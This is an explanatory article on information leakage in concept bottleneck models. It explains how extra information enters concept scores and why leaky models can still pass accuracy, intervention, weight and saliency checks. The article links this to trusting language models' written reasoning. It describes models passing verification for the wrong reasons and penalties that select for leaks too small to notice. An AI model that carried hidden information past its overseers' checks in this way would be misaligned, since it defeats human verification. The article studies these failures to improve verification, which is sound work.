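# Information leakage in concept bottleneck models and its consequences for verifying AI systems

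## What is a concept bottleneck model supposed to guarantee?

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that first estimates a fixed list of features people named in advance, such as "bone spur" or "black wing", and then computes its answer from those estimates alone. The numbers inside an ordinary neural network have no agreed meaning, but a concept bottleneck model has one layer in which each number estimates a named feature. A person can read that layer, overwrite an entry that looks wrong, and see how this affects the answer.

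That makes the design attractive to anyone who has to check why an AI system gave an answer, not just whether it was right. The design also presents a small-scale version of a larger problem, since language models now write out reasoning before they answer and overseers would like to rely on that text. The design's appeal depends on the labelled layer carrying only the information its labels describe. The layer often carries extra information, which researchers call leakage.

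### Grading a knee X-ray

Face-recognition and animal-recognition systems used the idea around 2009, before it had its current name, but networks without a bottleneck soon beat them on accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived it with modern networks. The paper's leading example is a model that helps a radiologist grade knee arthritis. The input x is an X-ray, and the label y is a standard severity grade, here on a scale from 0 to 3. The model uses x to predict ten concepts c, then uses those to predict y. Radiologists themselves use these concepts to settle the grade. Four record bone spurs at different spots on the thigh bone and shin bone, and the rest cover hardened bone and the narrowing of the joint space.

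The concept predictor g takes the X-ray and returns ten numbers, one per concept. The label predictor f takes those ten numbers and returns a grade. The prediction is f(g(x)), and all of the design's guarantees depend on this nesting. Since f never receives the X-ray, whatever affects the grade must pass through the ten numbers. Such a model is easy to build. Koh and colleagues took a standard image network, resized one layer to ten units, and added a penalty for each unit's deviation from its concept's label.

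Suppose the model reports a bone spur, but the radiologist can see that it is only a flaw in the image. She can intervene by replacing the model's value for the spur with the correct one, and f then computes a new grade. An intervention changes a number inside the model, not the knee itself, so it can improve the grade even if the concept doesn't cause the disease. For example, correcting the value for swelling could help even if swelling only accompanies arthritis. In simulated interventions that used the dataset's annotations in place of a radiologist's corrections, correcting just two concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

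Some of the "true" values may be wrong. In the study that supplied the X-rays, radiologists scored most of these features only in patients who had reached a threshold grade in at least one knee at some point. For everyone else, Koh and colleagues followed earlier work and entered zero, so a zero for "bone spur" can mean either that a radiologist found none or that nobody looked. Koh and colleagues also dropped eight other concepts, including cysts, because almost none of the X-rays showed them.

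### Three ways to train the two parts

Training needs examples that come with an input, its concept labels and its final label. Write L_C for the loss on the concepts, a measure of how far the predicted concepts fall from the true ones, and L_Y for the same measure on the final label. Koh and colleagues compared three procedures, each of which adds up its losses over all the training examples:

- Independent training fits g by minimising L_C(g(x), c) and separately fits f on the true concepts by minimising L_Y(f(c), y).
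- Sequential training fits g in the same way, and then fits f on g's outputs by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
- Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c).

The weight λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ approaches zero, the joint model becomes an ordinary network with a narrow layer, and as λ grows without limit, it approaches the sequential model. Koh and colleagues chose the λ that gave the best final accuracy among models that kept concept accuracy high, which was 1 for the X-rays and 0.01 for a second task, recognising bird species.

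In independent training, f learns from clean concept labels and receives g's imperfect estimates only when the model is in use. In sequential training, f learns from g's estimates, so it can adapt to patterns in them. Joint training also updates g to reduce errors in the final label, which shifts the concept scores towards values that improve the label prediction.

| Training | X-ray grade: root mean square error | Bird species: share wrong |
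|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The methods barely differed in concept accuracy, and on the bird task all three got about 97% of the concept labels right. A developer going by these figures would pick joint training, but the independent model had the lowest error once true values replaced all ten X-ray concepts, as one would expect, since its label predictor was trained on true values. When Koh and colleagues cut λ to 0.01 on the X-ray task, substituting the true concepts slightly raised the error, an early sign that interventions can be a misleading check.

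### What the label predictor receives

For a yes-or-no concept, g computes a raw score of any size and then converts it to a probability. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, distinguish models by what they pass to f. A soft concept is passed as a real number, such as 0.9 for "carnivore", while a hard concept is passed only as 0 or 1. They train the two parts of their hard model independently. To account for uncertainty, the model averages f's outputs over the possible combinations of zeros and ones, weighting each by the probability that g gives that combination.

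Whether a model passes on raw scores or probabilities affects interventions. The jointly trained bird model of Koh and colleagues passes on raw scores, and no finite raw score means "certainly present". To correct a concept, they therefore set its score to the 95th percentile of its training scores for "present" or the 5th for "absent". A variant that passed on probabilities responded better to interventions, but its species error was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the raw-score model.

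In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) represent each concept with a vector, called a concept embedding, instead of a single number. For each concept, the network uses the input to compute a "present" vector, an "absent" vector and a probability p that the concept holds. It then passes the blend p × present + (1 − p) × absent to f. If the model sets p to 0.1 but an expert knows that the concept is present, she can set p to 1 so that f receives only the "present" vector. Her correction determines which vector f receives, but the network still computes the contents of that vector from the image.

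Other designs give up the strict bottleneck by adding a side channel, an explicit path from input to label that bypasses the named concepts. Koh and colleagues considered this as a remedy for an incomplete list of concepts, but noted that nobody can cleanly correct a single concept when the direct path may also be drawing on it. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, reduce the many variants to one scheme, in which a further predictor computes a quantity z from the input and the label predictor takes both c and z. The z may be a few unlabelled units placed next to the concepts, as in one of the models that Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, or a switch that selects which of several learned logic rules the model applies to the concepts. By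 Debot and Marra's standard, a prediction is interpretable only if it rests exclusively on interpretable units. A side channel never meets that standard because no one has tied z to a human meaning, and in the extreme case the label predictor could ignore the concepts altogether.

### The bird dataset

The bird task uses a dataset common in this literature, usually called CUB. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, by Wah, Branson and colleagues, describes 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Online workers labelled each photograph for 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, such as belly colour. The workers were not birders, and they disagreed. One might call a belly red and another rufous. Koh and colleagues resolved these disagreements by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, they gave every crow that label. They then kept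 only the attributes that held for at least ten species, which left 112.

The vote gives every bird of a species in the training data the same concept labels. Koh and colleagues call this mostly accurate but list exceptions where the photograph hides a body part, females differ from males, or young birds differ from adults. Some labels are therefore wrong for their photographs. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) notes in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that the vote also makes the concept list complete by construction, because each species has its own concept profile.

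The cleaned labels depend only on a bird's species. A concept predictor could therefore in principle get all 112 right by recognising the species and filling in that species' labels, without using the wing when it reports the wing colour. A verifier could not detect this from concept accuracy. The X-ray data are better in this respect, since two knees with the same grade can have different concept labels.

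### Bits, coins and missing concepts

To call a concept list "complete", we need a way to measure what it leaves out, and information theory provides one. The entropy H of a variable is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a toss of a two-headed coin has an entropy of zero. The mutual information I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B) is the number of bits by which knowing B reduces uncertainty about A, where H(A|B) is the uncertainty about A that remains once B is known. Two fair coins tossed separately have zero mutual information, because seeing one doesn't reduce uncertainty about the other. If the coins are glued together so that they always land the same way up, their mutual information is one bit, because seeing one is enough to know the other.

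The separate coins can also serve as a prediction task. Let the input X be both coins, the label Y be "both are heads", and the only concept C be "the first coin is heads". The label is true one time in four, so its entropy is about 0.81 bits. Tails on the first coin makes the label false and leaves no uncertainty, while heads leaves one bit, because the label then depends on the second coin. On average, C leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty, so it provides about 0.31 bits of information about the label. X determines the label completely, so it contains 0.5 bits of information about the label that C lacks.

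That half bit is the conditional mutual information I(Y;X|C), and a concept set is incomplete when I(Y;X|C) > 0. Havasi and colleagues state that concept bottleneck models operate under the assumption that I(Y;X|C) = 0. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler test for incompleteness, H(Y|C) > 0. The two tests agree whenever the input fully determines the label, which Verghese and colleagues assume, but they can differ when the label is noisy. If two radiologists disagree about the same X-ray, some uncertainty about the grade will remain however closely the image is studied, and that uncertainty is not caused by missing concepts.

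An incomplete set of concepts limits accuracy. In the coin task, a model that receives only the true value of C can be right at most three times in four, while a model that sees both coins is always right. The ten X-ray concepts are much closer to sufficient. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) gave a label predictor the true values of all ten and measured an error of only 0.16 of a grade. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept sets are usually incomplete outside such benchmarks, because labelling every example is expensive and it is hard to know in advance which concepts a future task will need. That seems right, and it means that in most real uses the concepts lack information needed to predict the label, and training rewards the model for getting that information some other way.

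### What a verifier hopes to conclude

Someone who inspects the concept layer to check a model wants to know that each concept represents what its label describes, that the model's answer depends only on these concepts, and that correcting a concept corrects the answer. Margeloiu and colleagues call nearly the same aims interpretability, predictability and intervenability.

The usual evidence that a model's concepts have their stated meanings is concept accuracy on examples the model has not seen. The 97% on the birds is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a typical attribute is absent from about nine birds in ten, so a model that always answered "absent" would already score around 90%. A more serious problem would remain even at 100%, because a unit can predict its concept perfectly and still encode other information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar,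 Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) distinguishes a unit that encodes *all* of its concept from a unit that encodes *only* its concept. The concept loss rewards the first property but does not enforce the second, and in the worst case a unit could encode the entire input and still satisfy the loss.

If the model has no side channel, the form f(g(x)) guarantees that the grade depends only on the ten scores. But the verifier cares whether the grade depends only on the concepts themselves, such as bone spurs and joint spaces. That is true only if each score encodes only its concept.

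The most practical of these hopes is that correcting a concept corrects the answer, since this is how a doctor would use the model. Verghese and colleagues consider oversight meaningful only if corrections have predictable and beneficial effects. Espinosa Zarlenga treats the success of corrections as an operational test of whether the model uses its concepts correctly. That success depends on both parts of the model, because f must have learned a sensible rule for true concepts as well as for g's estimates of them.

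A model passes for the wrong reasons when it satisfies a check on its stated reasons but its answer depends on information those reasons do not express. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training can reinforce any feature that lowers the loss. Margeloiu and colleagues recall a classifier for huskies and wolves that relied on snow in the background, because snow was more common in the training photographs of one animal than of the other.

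An experiment by Koh and colleagues shows how this can affect the concept layer itself. They cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the pairings for the test. The ordinary network misidentified the species 63% of the time, compared with 48% to 50% for the concept bottleneck models, so the bottleneck helped. But the bottleneck models' concept error was about 7%, compared with 3% on the original photographs. Some of the rise may come from the pasting itself, but the likelier explanation for most of it is that g had learned to predict wing and beak concepts partly from the background. A verifier who tested the same model on the familiar backgrounds would have had little reason to suspect this.

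## How does extra information get into a concept score?

Leakage concerns the information contained in the concept scores, whereas the problem in the background experiment was that the concept predictor used the wrong part of the photograph. Leakage can occur even when every score falls on the correct side of 0.5. It has several causes, and the most basic one doesn't require flawed data or any exposure to the final label.

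### Distance from a boundary

A network that detects whether a concept is present in effect draws a boundary through the space of possible inputs. Its raw score and the probability computed from that score both depend on which side of the boundary an input lies and how far away it is. Two photographs without a black wing can receive probabilities of 0.02 and 0.30. Both have the label "absent", so the difference between the probabilities is information that the label doesn't contain.

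Mahinpei and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to test how useful such differences can be. Their model had to tell odd digits from even ones using only two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, so both concepts were absent from every image. The true concept labels therefore held no information about parity, and a model restricted to them should have been right half the time. They trained the concept predictor on the concepts alone, froze it, and trained a label predictor on its probabilities. The label predictor got 69% of the test digits right.

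The concept predictor was never given parity labels, so training can't have taught it to encode parity. Mahinpei and colleagues computed the single direction along which the images vary most, and found that the "is 4" and "is 5" scores followed it fairly closely, with correlations of −0.72 and −0.67. An image's position along that direction alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy. The scores therefore roughly tracked a general feature of the handwriting that happens to vary with parity.

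*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) shows the same effect in a simpler setting. The data are points scattered around four centres on a plane, at heights of −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is "in the upper half", and the clusters are labelled 0, 1, 0 and 1 from bottom to top. Each half contains one cluster with each label, so knowing the concept doesn't help predict the label. But if the raw score is a point's height, the four centres receive probabilities of about 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88, and each of these values can be matched to a label. In the experiment, soft concepts gave 85.6% accuracy and hard concepts 49.5%. Extracting the extra information didn't require a sophisticated network, since the label predictor just gave each point the majority label of its three nearest neighbours in score space. The same method reached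 67.3% on the parity task with soft concepts, close to the original result.

Mahinpei and colleagues also tested concepts that have no meaning, unlike "is 4" and "is 5", which are facts about digits and so arguably related to parity. Using only images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, they defined each concept by giving every pixel a random weight between 0 and 1 and calling the concept "true" for images whose weighted sum fell below a random threshold. One such soft concept predicted parity with 59% accuracy, ten with 83% and a hundred with 92%. A network that received all the pixels reached 99%.

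Leakage accounts for only part of that 92%. Every weight is positive, so each random concept roughly measures how much ink the digit uses, and a 1 or a 7 tends to use less than a 0 or a 6. The concepts' true labels therefore carry some information about parity, and hard versions of the concepts also beat chance. A fairer measure of leakage is the advantage of soft concepts over hard ones, which grew from 3 percentage points with one concept to 14 with a hundred.

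Another of their experiments uses concepts that are relevant to the task. The data have two features and three mutually exclusive concepts, and the true concepts predict the label with 74.5% accuracy. A label predictor using scores from a concept predictor that picked the right concept 87% of the time reached 95.9% accuracy. Error-prone estimates of the concepts should predict the label less accurately than the true concepts do, so the scores must have carried other information. When Mahinpei and colleagues plotted the scores, they found that the concept predictor had only mildly stretched and rotated the original data. Squeezing the scores into the range from 0 to 1 distorted the data more, and label accuracy fell to 89.5%. The amount of leakage therefore depended on a routine choice of output function, even with the same concepts and data.

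Mahinpei and colleagues warn that a concept score can predict a label well without showing that the concept and the label go together in the data. For example, the score for "increased tremors" may predict Parkinson's disease because of other information that varies with distance from the tremor boundary.

Some of the extra information is legitimate, however. Lockhart and colleagues built a second dataset in which the concept is impossible to determine for every point with label 0 and clear for every point with label 1. Uncertainty about the concept is then the best available clue to the label, and soft concepts gave 99.7% accuracy against 51.9% for hard ones. A doctor may likewise learn something from how hard a bone spur is to make out. This information still counts as leakage under the definition used here, because the concept's true label doesn't contain it, but a probability that accurately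 expressed the uncertainty would convey it too. A verifier who wants soft concepts to express uncertainty therefore has to accept some information beyond the concepts' true labels.

### When both parts train together

In the parity experiment, the label predictor used whatever information the finished concept predictor's scores contained. Joint training also lets the final label influence the scores themselves. Havasi and colleagues give the example of a classifier that tells cats from dogs using the concepts "fur" and "tail". Both animals have fur and a tail, so the true concepts can't separate them. But a jointly trained concept predictor can score fur slightly higher than tail for cats and slightly lower for dogs, so the label predictor can tell them apart by comparing the two scores.

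Havasi and colleagues describe this trade in words, and some invented numbers show how good a bargain it is. Suppose that cats and dogs are equally common and that, without leakage, the model would give every animal 0.95 for fur and 0.95 for tail. With leakage, cats get (0.95, 0.90) and dogs get (0.90, 0.95). The usual loss for a concept that is truly present is −ln p, where p is its predicted probability. One score per animal has dropped from 0.95 to 0.90, so the concept loss rises by

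−ln 0.90 − (−ln 0.95) = ln(0.95/0.90) ≈ 0.054.

Without the leak, the best the label predictor can do is give each animal a 50% chance of being a cat, which gives a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.693. With the leak, the label loss can fall almost to zero. The joint objective multiplies the concept loss by λ, so leaking lowers the total loss as long as 0.054λ is less than 0.693, or λ is below about 13. At λ = 1, the drop in label loss is nearly thirteen times the rise in concept loss.

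Setting λ to 20 would make this particular leak raise the total loss, but a smaller leak would replace it. If the gap between the two scores is δ, the concept loss rises by ln(0.95/(0.95 − δ)), which is close to δ/0.95 when δ is small. The label loss can still fall by up to ln 2, provided that the label predictor can amplify the gap. A simple label predictor could do this by multiplying the gap by a weight w and converting the result into a probability. Its label loss would then be ln(1 + e^(−wδ)), which falls to 0.01 when wδ is about 4.6.

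| Gap between the scores | Rise in concept loss | λ above which the leak stops paying | Weight needed for a label loss of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.054 | 13 | 92 |
| 0.01 | 0.011 | 66 | 460 |
| 0.001 | 0.0011 | 658 | 4,600 |

For any fixed λ, some gap is small enough to lower the total loss, so no finite penalty on concept errors rules out leakage in principle. In practice, the enormous weights needed to use a tiny gap are hard to learn, and noise in the scores would hide the gap. A large λ should therefore reduce leakage without eliminating it. The example also overstates how much the gap raises the concept loss if 0.95 is a calibrated estimate, meaning that 19 in 20 such animals really do show the feature. The concept loss is then at its minimum at 0.95 and nearly flat around it, so halving a small gap cuts the increase to about a quarter.

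The experimental results are broadly consistent with this. Havasi and colleagues trained soft joint models on the bird photographs and counted how often all 112 concepts were right at once. This happened for 47.9% of the photographs with λ at 0.1, but for only 0.1% with λ at 0.01. Accuracy on the species barely changed, falling from 82.7% to 82.1%. The weaker penalty made the scores represent the concepts much less faithfully, but they were still about as useful for predicting the species.

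In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) trained joint models on synthetic data and found that their estimate of leakage fell as λ rose, though they call the experiment preliminary. Raising λ further is unlikely to remove all leakage, because a joint model approaches a sequential one as λ grows, and the parity test shows that sequential models also leak.

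### One concept doing the work of ten

Margeloiu and colleagues found an especially clear case in the knee X-rays. They trained models whose bottleneck held just one of the ten concepts, repeating this for each concept. As a benchmark, they trained a label predictor on the concept's true value. One concept gives limited information about the grade, so a model that used only that concept should have had an error close to the benchmark. The errors below are root mean square errors, in grades.

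| What the label predictor receives | Lowest error with one concept | Highest error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from joint training | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Scores from sequential training | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Scores from independent training | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True values | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

Removing nine concepts hardly affected the joint models' error. Their lowest error, 0.44, matches that of the ordinary network that Koh and colleagues trained without concepts. It came from a model that kept one of the two least informative concepts, whose true value alone gave an error of 0.80, so the unit named after this concept was evidently conveying the grade. These models used λ = 1, the value that Koh and colleagues had chosen for the X-rays, so the penalty had not been set unusually low to produce the effect. However, Margeloiu and colleagues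 report only the error in the grade, so it is unclear how well each lone unit still predicted its own concept.

They concluded that sequential and independent models have no incentive to leak and perform about as well as the true concept. That is a fair contrast with the joint models, but the sequential models did slightly better than the true concept for nine of the ten concepts, by up to 0.09 of a grade, even though their scores were only estimates. Distance from the boundary would explain that. Bad labels would also explain part of it, because many of the zeros in this dataset mean that nobody checked for the concept, and an estimate made from the X-ray could be closer to the truth than such a label.

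### Missing concepts and coarse ones

A model with one concept out of ten has an extremely incomplete concept set. Mahinpei and colleagues studied incompleteness on data where they could work out exactly what was missing. They drew three numbers independently from a bell curve centred on zero and defined three concepts, each indicating whether one of the numbers is positive. The label is true when at least two of the numbers are positive. The model receives only seven non-linear functions of the three numbers.

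They then deleted the third concept. If the first two numbers have the same sign, they determine the label. In the other half of cases the third number decides it, and someone who knows only the first two concepts has to guess. This limits accuracy to 75% and leaves half a bit of uncertainty about the label, the same amount as in the coin task. Another common measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. With the true values of the two remaining concepts, the highest possible AUC is 0.875.

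A jointly trained model with just those two concepts reached 0.999. It must have recovered the third concept almost perfectly in the undecided cases, through two units labelled with the other concepts. Each unit still ranked its own concept very well, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98. Each also predicted the third concept with an AUC of about 0.75, compared with about 0.65 when that concept had its own unit. Neither unit alone had enough information about the third concept to explain the near-perfect result, so the label predictor must have been combining them. Someone who inspected the units one at a time would have underestimated the leak.

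Mahinpei and colleagues added a third unit without a label, hoping it would capture the missing third concept and keep that information out of the other two units. They report that it didn't do so consistently, with an average AUC of 0.4 and a spread of 0.4 across training runs. However, an AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, because it means the unit's scores are reversed. Training gave the spare unit no reason to prefer one direction, so it may often have captured the concept in reverse. The labelled units are better evidence of whether the remedy worked, and they still predicted the missing concept with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69. The spare unit seems to have removed most of the leakage added by leaving out a concept, but not the entanglement that was present even with a complete list of concepts.

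A list can also be incomplete because its concepts are too coarse. In another toy example from the same paper, customers buy acidic grapefruit and small apples. The concepts "is grapefruit" and "is apple" are useless for predicting sales, because about half of each fruit sells. Splitting them into "acidic grapefruit" and "small apple" makes the prediction perfect. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that leakage can help find such gaps. If soft scores predict the label much better than the hard versions, an expert should consider whether the concepts need replacing or dividing.

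A model can become much more accurate by using information that its concepts leave out. Espinosa Zarlenga trained bird models on only 22 of the 112 concepts. An independently trained model, which has little opportunity to leak, identified 47.6% of the birds, while a model with 500 additional unlabelled units identified 73.3%.

### A label predictor too simple for its task

Leakage can also improve label predictions when the concepts fully determine the label. Suppose the label is true when exactly one of two concepts is present, and all four combinations are equally common. Many designers use a linear label predictor, which adds up weighted concept values and compares the total with a threshold, because people find the weights easy to interpret. If each concept value is only zero or one, even the best weights get just three of the four combinations right.

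Joint training has a way round this. Imagine that the concept predictor reports the following scores:

| Concepts truly present | First score | Second score | Sum | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | False |
| First only | 0.95 | 0.40 | 1.35 | True |
| Second only | 0.40 | 0.95 | 1.35 | True |
| Both | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 | False |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, and a linear rule now works, because the label is true exactly when the sum exceeds 1.2. The concept predictor has done the part of the calculation that the label predictor couldn't. As a result, the first score now depends on the second concept. It reveals the label completely on its own, even though the true value of the first concept alone provides no information about the label. Together, the two scores contain no more information about the label than the two true concepts do. The extra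 information appears only when each score is considered individually, as a person would do to find out what each concept contributes.

These numbers are again an illustration. They prove that such a solution exists and that the joint objective can reward it, but not that training will find it.

Havasi and colleagues identify a related weakness in the concept predictor, which usually estimates each concept separately. If an animal must have either fur or scales, but not both, and the image is too blurred to show which, the predictor outputs 0.5 for each. Treating the two as independent then implies a one-in-four chance that the animal has both. A hard model that averages over the possible combinations gives weight to this impossible one, whereas a soft model's label predictor can learn that (0.5, 0.5) means "one or the other". Havasi and colleagues count this among the reasons soft models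 tend to predict the label better, and it applies even when the list of concepts is complete.

### Representations with room to spare

All of these effects require a concept score that can hold more information than its concept needs. A yes-or-no label holds at most one bit, while a soft score is a real number that can take a vast range of values, and any capacity the concept doesn't use can carry other information. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) note in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* that early models passed on real numbers, that recent work has extended these to vectors, and that researchers regard the concept embeddings of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues as the state of the art. Vectors can hold even more extra information, and a yes-or-no label constrains very little of what they contain.

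Some designers have tried to keep extra information out of rich representations by making their dimensions uncorrelated. Concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin proposed in 2020, does this to a network layer and rotates the layer until chosen dimensions line up with chosen concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues tested it on the task of deciding whether a digit from 1 to 6 is less than 4. They aligned one dimension with "is 1" and another with "is 2", and left out "is 3". To make the test demanding, they analysed a training run that had passed all three purity checks that Chen, Bei and Rudin recommend.

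A small network then learned to predict each concept from a single dimension. It was over 95% accurate for every concept and every dimension, including dimensions that belonged to a different concept. Each concept holds for one digit in six, so always answering "no" would be right only about 83% of the time.

Mahinpei and colleagues give two reasons why the purity checks missed this. First, each "dimension" in such a network is a grid of numbers spread over the image. The checks reduce the grid to one summary value, while later layers can use all of it. Second, uncorrelated quantities can still be closely dependent. If A is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and B is the square of A, their correlation is zero, yet A determines B. The leakage also made the model's weights misleading. "Is 1" and "is 2" matter equally to whether a digit is below 4, but the model's final weights for them were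 0.874 and 0.056, so someone who read these weights as measures of importance would have thought the first concept about fifteen times as important as the second.

### Leakage without concealment

None of these mechanisms rewards a model for hiding information. In the parity test, the concept predictor wasn't even rewarded for carrying the extra information, because it finished training before the label predictor existed. Extra room in a representation also allows leakage without rewarding it.

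Joint training rewards the model for predicting the label correctly, which can push extra information into the concept scores. This pressure increases when concepts are missing or the label predictor is too simple. No term in the objective measures whether a person could tell what the model uses the scores for, so a model would leak just as readily if its developers had never intended to look at the concept layer.

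The concept penalty can still produce something that resembles concealment. In the fur-and-tail example, a gap of 0.05 between the scores no longer lowers the total loss once λ passes 13, while a gap of 0.001 still lowers it at λ = 600. A developer who raises λ to reduce leakage is therefore also selecting, at least in principle, for leaks too small to notice. Someone who glances at scores of 0.950 for fur and 0.949 for tail will correctly conclude that the animal has both, and may not notice the gap.

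## Can a leaky model pass the usual checks?

A verifier would measure the accuracy of the predicted concepts and labels, correct some concepts to see how the predicted label changes, inspect the label predictor's weights, and map which pixels each concept score depends on. A leaky model can pass each of these checks, for a different reason in each case.

### Pairs of models with the same accuracy

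In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini and colleagues picked pairs of models that a developer couldn't tell apart by accuracy. They used three artificial datasets where the concepts fully determine the label. The first closely resembles Mahinpei and colleagues' dataset, which has three concepts derived from three hidden numbers. The second, dSprites, has small black-and-white pictures of a square, an ellipse or a heart, with five concepts for shape, size, rotation and position. The third, 3dshapes, has pictures of a coloured object in a room, with six concepts and 12 labels. The models in each pair differ only in λ, the weight on concept errors, or in whether they pass on probabilities or raw scores.

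| Data | Model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three hidden numbers | Probabilities, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| Three hidden numbers | Raw scores, λ = 5 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| dSprites | Raw scores, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| dSprites | Raw scores, λ = 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | Probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
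| 3dshapes | Probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

The concept AUCs match just as closely. Only the last column separates the models, and it comes from a simple subtraction:

intervention score = reference accuracy − accuracy with true concepts.

The accuracy with true concepts is the model's accuracy when the true values replace all of its concept scores. The reference accuracy is that of the same type of label predictor trained separately on true concepts. With this reference, the score doesn't penalise a model just because its label predictor is too weak for the task.

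On 3dshapes the reference accuracy is 1.000, so a score of 0.674 means that the second model got only about a third of the labels right once all its concepts were set to their true values. The first model still got all of them right. Both models had already put practically every concept on the correct side of 0.5, so supplying the true values amounted to rounding their concept scores to 0 or 1. Rounding lowered the second model's accuracy by two thirds, so its label predictor must have depended on the part of each concept score that rounding removes.

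A plot of the scores would have revealed more than the accuracy figures. In a simpler task, where the label is true if at least one of two concepts is present, Parisini and colleagues compared a hard model with two soft ones. The soft model with λ at 1 had essentially the same concept accuracy as the hard model, but its scores for the first concept also varied with the label and the other concept. With λ at 0.01, those scores were distributed more like the label than like the concept. Concept accuracy doesn't capture these differences because it only counts whether each score falls on the correct side of 0.5.

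### What an intervention score can prove

Parisini and colleagues describe poor performance under intervention as a perfectly specific sign of leakage, meaning that it occurs only in models that leak. They reason that if every score held only its own concept, replacing the scores with the true values would give the label predictor the same information in a cleaner form. A drop in accuracy therefore suggests that the label predictor was using other information in the scores.

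This argument assumes that the concept predictor is accurate. Suppose it can't detect bone spurs and gives every knee the same score. A label predictor trained on those scores can't learn what a bone spur implies, so it may still be wrong when a radiologist enters the correct value. The intervention score would then be poor without any leakage. A label predictor that has only received scores between 0.4 and 0.6 might also make errors when it receives 0 and 1. The matched pairs rule out the first explanation, because their concept predictors almost never erred. The evidence against the second explanation is that two direct measures of leakage, the CTL and ICL scores, also identified the second model in each pair as the leakier one.

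A good result proves much less, as the earlier two-coin example shows. The label is "both are heads", and the only concept is "the first coin is heads". Suppose the concept predictor outputs 0 when the first coin is tails, 0.6 when only the first coin is heads, and 1 when both are heads. The concept score is always on the correct side of 0.5, and a label predictor that answers "both heads" for scores above 0.8 is always right. Supplying the true concept turns 0.6 into 1, so the model wrongly answers "both heads" for a quarter of the tosses, and its accuracy drops to 75%. But 75% is also the best any label predictor can do from the first coin alone. The intervention score is therefore 0.75 − 0.75 = 0, which is a perfect result, even though the model's extra accuracy came entirely from leakage.

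A verifier who compared the accuracy before and after the correction would still notice the drop. Concept embedding models can avoid this drop, because their "present" and "absent" vectors still depend on the image after a correction. Parisini and colleagues found that these models can reach an intervention score of about zero when both vectors carry a lot of information about the label. In the coin task, a "present" vector that also recorded the second coin would keep the accuracy at 100% after the correction, for an intervention score of −0.25. A clearly negative score is itself a sign of leakage, since a label predictor that uses only the true concepts can't be more accurate than the best possible predictor based on those concepts.

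Researchers still cite successful corrections as evidence that a model is free of leakage. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that accuracy on the bird photographs rises steadily as true values replace more groups of concepts, and concludes that leakage is minimal. The rise shows that the label predictor responds well to correct values, but a leaky model's predictor can do the same. The separate leakage scores that the paper also reports are therefore needed to support its conclusion.

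### Where the concept scores come from

A saliency map colours each pixel by how much it contributed to a chosen output. Earlier maps for the bird task, including some by Margeloiu and colleagues, showed concept predictors relying on pixels mostly unrelated to the concept. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, asked whether the dataset was the cause. Each of their images shows three playing cards, the concepts indicate which cards are present, and the label is the rank of the poker hand.

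When the cards were dealt at random from the whole deck, typically 70% to 80% of the positive contributions to a card's score came from that card. In another version, every hand of a given rank contained the same three cards. The two, three and four of hearts always appeared together, for example, so nothing in training distinguished one from another. Most concept scores then also drew on the wrong cards, although concept accuracy was 99.99%, slightly higher than the 99.93% for random hands. On chest X-rays, the scores for different findings drew on different parts of the image, but on average less than 40% of the positive contributions fell inside the areas that radiologists had outlined.

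A map can therefore expose a problem that concept accuracy misses, but a good one doesn't rule out leakage, because it shows where a score's information comes from, not what the score encodes. In the parity experiment, the "is 4" score leaked parity even though it could draw only on the handwritten digit, which is the right source for that concept.

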